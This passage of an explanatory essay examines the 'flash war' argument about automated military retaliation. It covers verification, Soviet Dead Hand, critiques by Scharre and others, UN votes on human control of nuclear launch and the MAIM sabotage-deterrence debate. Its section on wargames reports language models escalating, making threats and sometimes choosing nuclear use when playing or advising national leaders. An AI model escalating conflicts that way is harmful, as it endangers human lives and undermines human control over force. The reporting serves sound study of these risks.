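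| Monopoly on the largest-scale computing | Proposals for an international "CERN for AI" | The organisation in control would need the right mission |

A norm against automated retaliation avoids part of the first problem because it prohibits one use of AI, so nobody has to decide which abilities are too dangerous. The monopoly would do less to prevent a flash war, because automated retaliation doesn't need the most advanced AI. The trading programs in the Flash Crash ran on 2010 computers.

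Verification could let a rival rely on a promise, but it is difficult here. Hendrycks expects computing power to be easier to monitor than data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and track. Future chips might also help show whether someone is using them to train a large AI model. None of this would reveal whether a retaliation system waits for human approval. The same computers could run it either way, and a government could remove the approval step during a crisis, after the inspectors had left.

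The history of biological weapons shows that restraint can fail without verification. Hendrycks writes that Richard Nixon's 1969 decision to end the US biological weapons program helped create the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly continued its own program. The textbook's first chapter describes a 1979 accident in which anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

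According to Hendrycks, an agreement must be much stricter if a single violation could be catastrophic. A single violation is less likely to cause a flash war than some other catastrophes, because a flash war needs at least two automated sides. If one state cheated and its system fired by mistake, people on the other side would still decide how to respond, although the attack would be real.

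## How the argument has been used, disputed and tested

The textbook opens with promotional endorsements from three academics, none of whom mentions war. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal calls it "an important resource", David Krueger of Cambridge calls it a "must-read", and Boaz Barak of Harvard recommends it even to people who disagree with some of Hendrycks's arguments.

The overview has become teaching material. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, draws heavily on it in a text about how AI could worsen existing dangers. The text reproduces a long extract on bioterrorism and shorter ones on disinformation and the concentration of power. On war, BlueDot uses its own words and makes a milder point, that autonomous weapons without proper oversight "could inadvertently initiate violent conflicts or expand their scope". It also warns that leaders might trust an AI system's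 bad advice about escalation.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a web page called *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024) that directs readers to the flash war story, "Automated Warfare", by its page number in the overview. The web page also links to *Artificial Escalation*, the institute's short film about AI in nuclear command, and quotes a warning that algorithms wiped out a trillion dollars "in the blink of an eye" in 2010. That wording makes the Flash Crash sound faster and more automatic than it was.

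### Fast decisions, slow weapons

There is little direct criticism of the flash war passage, and the main objections are to the general idea. One is that missiles and troops take time to move, even if computers can decide instantly. This objection has come up in discussion of Ruhl (2022), *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, a report for philanthropists published a year before the overview.

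Scharre accepted this point in *Army of None* and repeats it in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. He thinks a missile exchange might take several hours, and that even a lightning ground invasion would take days. He expects it to be 30 or 40 years before machines fight large battles too fast for people to manage, though he admits AI keeps advancing faster than he predicts. He still makes an exception for cyberspace, where he thinks competition will push people out of decisions much sooner. Russian cyberattacks have taken down some Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds.

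The reply is that a fast cyber exchange could start a slower war. If two automated systems were attacking each other's networks, one attack might spread by accident into a network that carries warnings or orders for nuclear forces. The government that owns the network might think its rival was trying to disable its weapons before a first strike. Even if the exchange lasted only seconds, that government's frightened leaders would then have to decide whether to launch while they still could.

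Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, support this reply, although they don't discuss the overview. Some equipment serves both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Cyberattackers are also hard to identify quickly, so a third country could use a cyberattack to set two nuclear powers against each other.

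This version of the argument differs from the one about a nuclear war fought in seconds, and is more plausible. Automation starts the crisis, but people still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A rule that keeps people in charge of launch would therefore help, as long as they had time to find out what had happened.

The number of people a flash war could kill also depends on its connection to nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They doubt that autonomous weapons could cause one by themselves in the near term. They discuss an estimate by Anthony Aguirre based on small killer drones that cost $100 each. If half of them worked and delivery doubled the price, each death would cost $400, so killing a million people would cost $400 million.

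A major power could afford that, but it would need two million drones. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 forecast that countries would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. The war in Ukraine suggests this forecast was far too low, since Scharre describes tens of thousands of drones on the front lines there, most of them remotely controlled. Nuclear arsenals already exist, however, and Maas and colleagues see a much higher risk of catastrophe from combining AI with nuclear weapons.

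### Would commanders give up control?

Commanders in the US and China know that AI makes mistakes, which also gives them a reason to keep people in charge. Scharre says that senior US officers generally want a human in the loop, even though official policy doesn't require one for every weapon. Chinese officers have described similar doubts to him.

Human soldiers can also follow vague orders. A commander can tell them to defend themselves but not to start a war, and trust them to work out what that means. Scharre isn't sure that AI systems would understand the consequences the same way, and he thinks more autonomy would have made the Cuban Missile Crisis more likely to escalate. He also disputes that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. Bloomberg journalists estimated that AI made up about 1 percent of US defence spending, and he says AI is "not even a priority" at that level.

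The officers in the overview's story automate reluctantly, because they fear their rivals will. Robert Work has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but faster ones. Scharre agrees that the pressure to automate is strong in some kinds of combat. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since at least the 1980s, because people may be too slow to do it. He sees much less reason to automate decisions about escalation, where a mistake could do far more harm than a few minutes' delay.

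Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear retaliation when it deployed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to Maas and colleagues, once someone switched it on in a crisis, it would launch the country's nuclear weapons semi-automatically if it detected signs of a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin. A few human operators remained part of the system.

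Perimeter is better evidence than MonsterMind that a state might automate retaliation, because the Soviet Union deployed it. A false alarm alone could not trigger Perimeter while the Kremlin could still be reached, a safeguard that the systems in the overview's story lack. Maas and colleagues found that few states today are seriously interested in automating nuclear command, though some US commentators have called for an American Dead Hand.

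Scharre also says there are no real historical examples of accidental wars. He doubts that a collision between US and Chinese drones would cause a full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse. The lack of examples is less reassuring when retaliation is automated, because leaders in past crises had a chance to decide that an incident wasn't worth a war.

AI could help leaders recognise a false alarm. Scharre suggests training a system to argue that a warning is mistaken, so that officers remember to check whether a training tape or a faulty sensor caused it. He would not trust a system that estimated the probability of an attack, because nobody has data from real surprise nuclear attacks to test it on. The Soviet Union tried something similar in the 1980s with VRYAN, a computer system that looked for signs of US preparations, such as growing stocks in blood banks. Much of its data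 was worthless because KGB officers had an incentive to file reports whether or not they had learned anything.

### Crises played by language models

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play or advise national leaders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which models managed a simulated 14-day crisis by choosing from 27 actions. They tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and showed no predictable pattern.

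*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a newer simulation that includes accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players predicted the other's move, then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

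Occasionally the program replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only that player knew it was an accident. The game's memory rules may have made such accidents hard to forgive, because players gradually forgot most past moves but kept remembering any that went far beyond what the rival had signalled.

Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Time limits had a large effect on win rates. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a deadline, while Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 percent. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so these percentages could easily change with more games.

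Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested single decisions on a much larger scale. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation, and varied the country and the wording. Each model answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, and every model chose actual use in less than 2 percent.

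The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed in only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and in 24 percent a model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also the most likely to use nuclear weapons. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues note that some differences between countries may reflect real strategy.

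A small chance of nuclear use per decision can add up over a crisis. If a system had a 1 percent chance of choosing to use nuclear weapons at each decision, and the decisions were independent, it would have about a 10 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten decisions. Real decisions in a crisis would depend on one another, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Neither study measures the risk of a flash war. The benchmark's scenarios have no opponent that responds, so two sides can't escalate in response to each other. Payne's players do respond to each other, but they act as heads of state and write about 780,000 words explaining their strategy. An automated retaliation system might follow a fixed rule and react to sensor data within seconds. A closer test would connect two such systems whose designers hadn't seen each other's rules, give one of them a false alarm, and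 measure how often people managed to stop the exchange.

The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. In an earlier US–China wargame that Payne cites, language models were more aggressive than national security experts. Payne also cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave less to human control. This result supports Hendrycks's point that a government might automate retaliation to deter its rivals.

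### Promises about nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. India repeated its commitment in February 2026 (News On AIR, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a joint statement to this effect in November 2024. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* reports that the position entered US law a few weeks later. Founders Pledge, a charity, had helped fund talks between the two countries beforehand.

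On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The table shows the states' promises alongside their votes. The votes come from *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

| State | Has affirmed human control of nuclear use | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
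|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Against |
| Russia | Yes | Against |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Against |
| France | Yes | Against |
| China | Yes | Abstained |
| India | Yes | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Yes | Abstained |
| Israel | No | Against |
| North Korea | No | Against |

The resolution urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that explicitly affirm human control (RSIS, 2026). Four states that had already affirmed human control voted against the resolution, so their votes don't mean they want automated launch. They may not want the General Assembly to set the terms.

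Those terms remain vague, and *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. According to SIPRI (2026), the US policy of 2022 requires a human in the loop at every step essential to preparing or carrying out a decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, not just at the final order. For conventional weapons, the United States calls only for human judgement over the use of force.

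A leader could keep a narrow promise by approving a launch that an AI system had recommended with only seconds left to decide. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes, as a stricter minimum, that leaders should know which assessments came from AI, be able to question them, and have the time and authority to disregard them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which might serve some of the same functions as circuit breakers in markets. Neither the Biden–Xi statement nor the other nuclear promises cover retaliation in cyberspace.

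Scharre would like all the nuclear powers to promise to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. He doesn't know how they could verify this, but he thinks verification may matter less here than for other weapons. If the United States keeps people in charge because it considers automated launch unwise, it has no reason to automate when a rival does. This is an exception to the textbook's model of a race.

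### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks later proposed a form of deterrence himself in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. The paper concerns a race to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. The three men expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that could give its owner overwhelming power, and call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to missile strikes.

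The overview warned that deterrence can reduce attacks without reducing accidents, and the same objection applies to MAIM. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service. US officials see the stockpiling, wrongly conclude that China is racing ahead, and activate their sabotage plans, which could lead to retaliation and escalation. Arnold adds that if each side expects the other to attack its AI projects, both have a reason to attack first.

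In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to several critics, including Arnold. Their essay and Arnold's both appeared in AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits and the Center for AI Safety funds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause mistaken escalation, but they argue that the danger comes from the AI race and would exist without MAIM. They want states to reduce it by discussing which projects are unacceptable, agreeing on steps of escalation in advance, and inspecting each other's data centres.

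They also argue that states would have time to act. They say most projections allow months or years between AI systems taking over AI research and the arrival of superintelligence. If that is right, a government could investigate a suspicious project before attacking it, whereas people in a flash war lack the time to do so. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks the process might take only days or weeks. Governments might then automate the sabotage as well, and the danger would be much more like the one in the overview.

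Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter a rival even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. But if states expect secret sabotage, they may mistake an ordinary data centre failure for an attack and retaliate against a country that did nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. In Payne's simulation with language models, threats more often made the other side escalate, though the models may be a poor guide to what governments would do.

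Inspections and agreed limits would make such mistakes less likely, but they require rivals to cooperate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty. Those forms would have to rely more on spying, so they would do the least to prevent the accidents the overview warned about.
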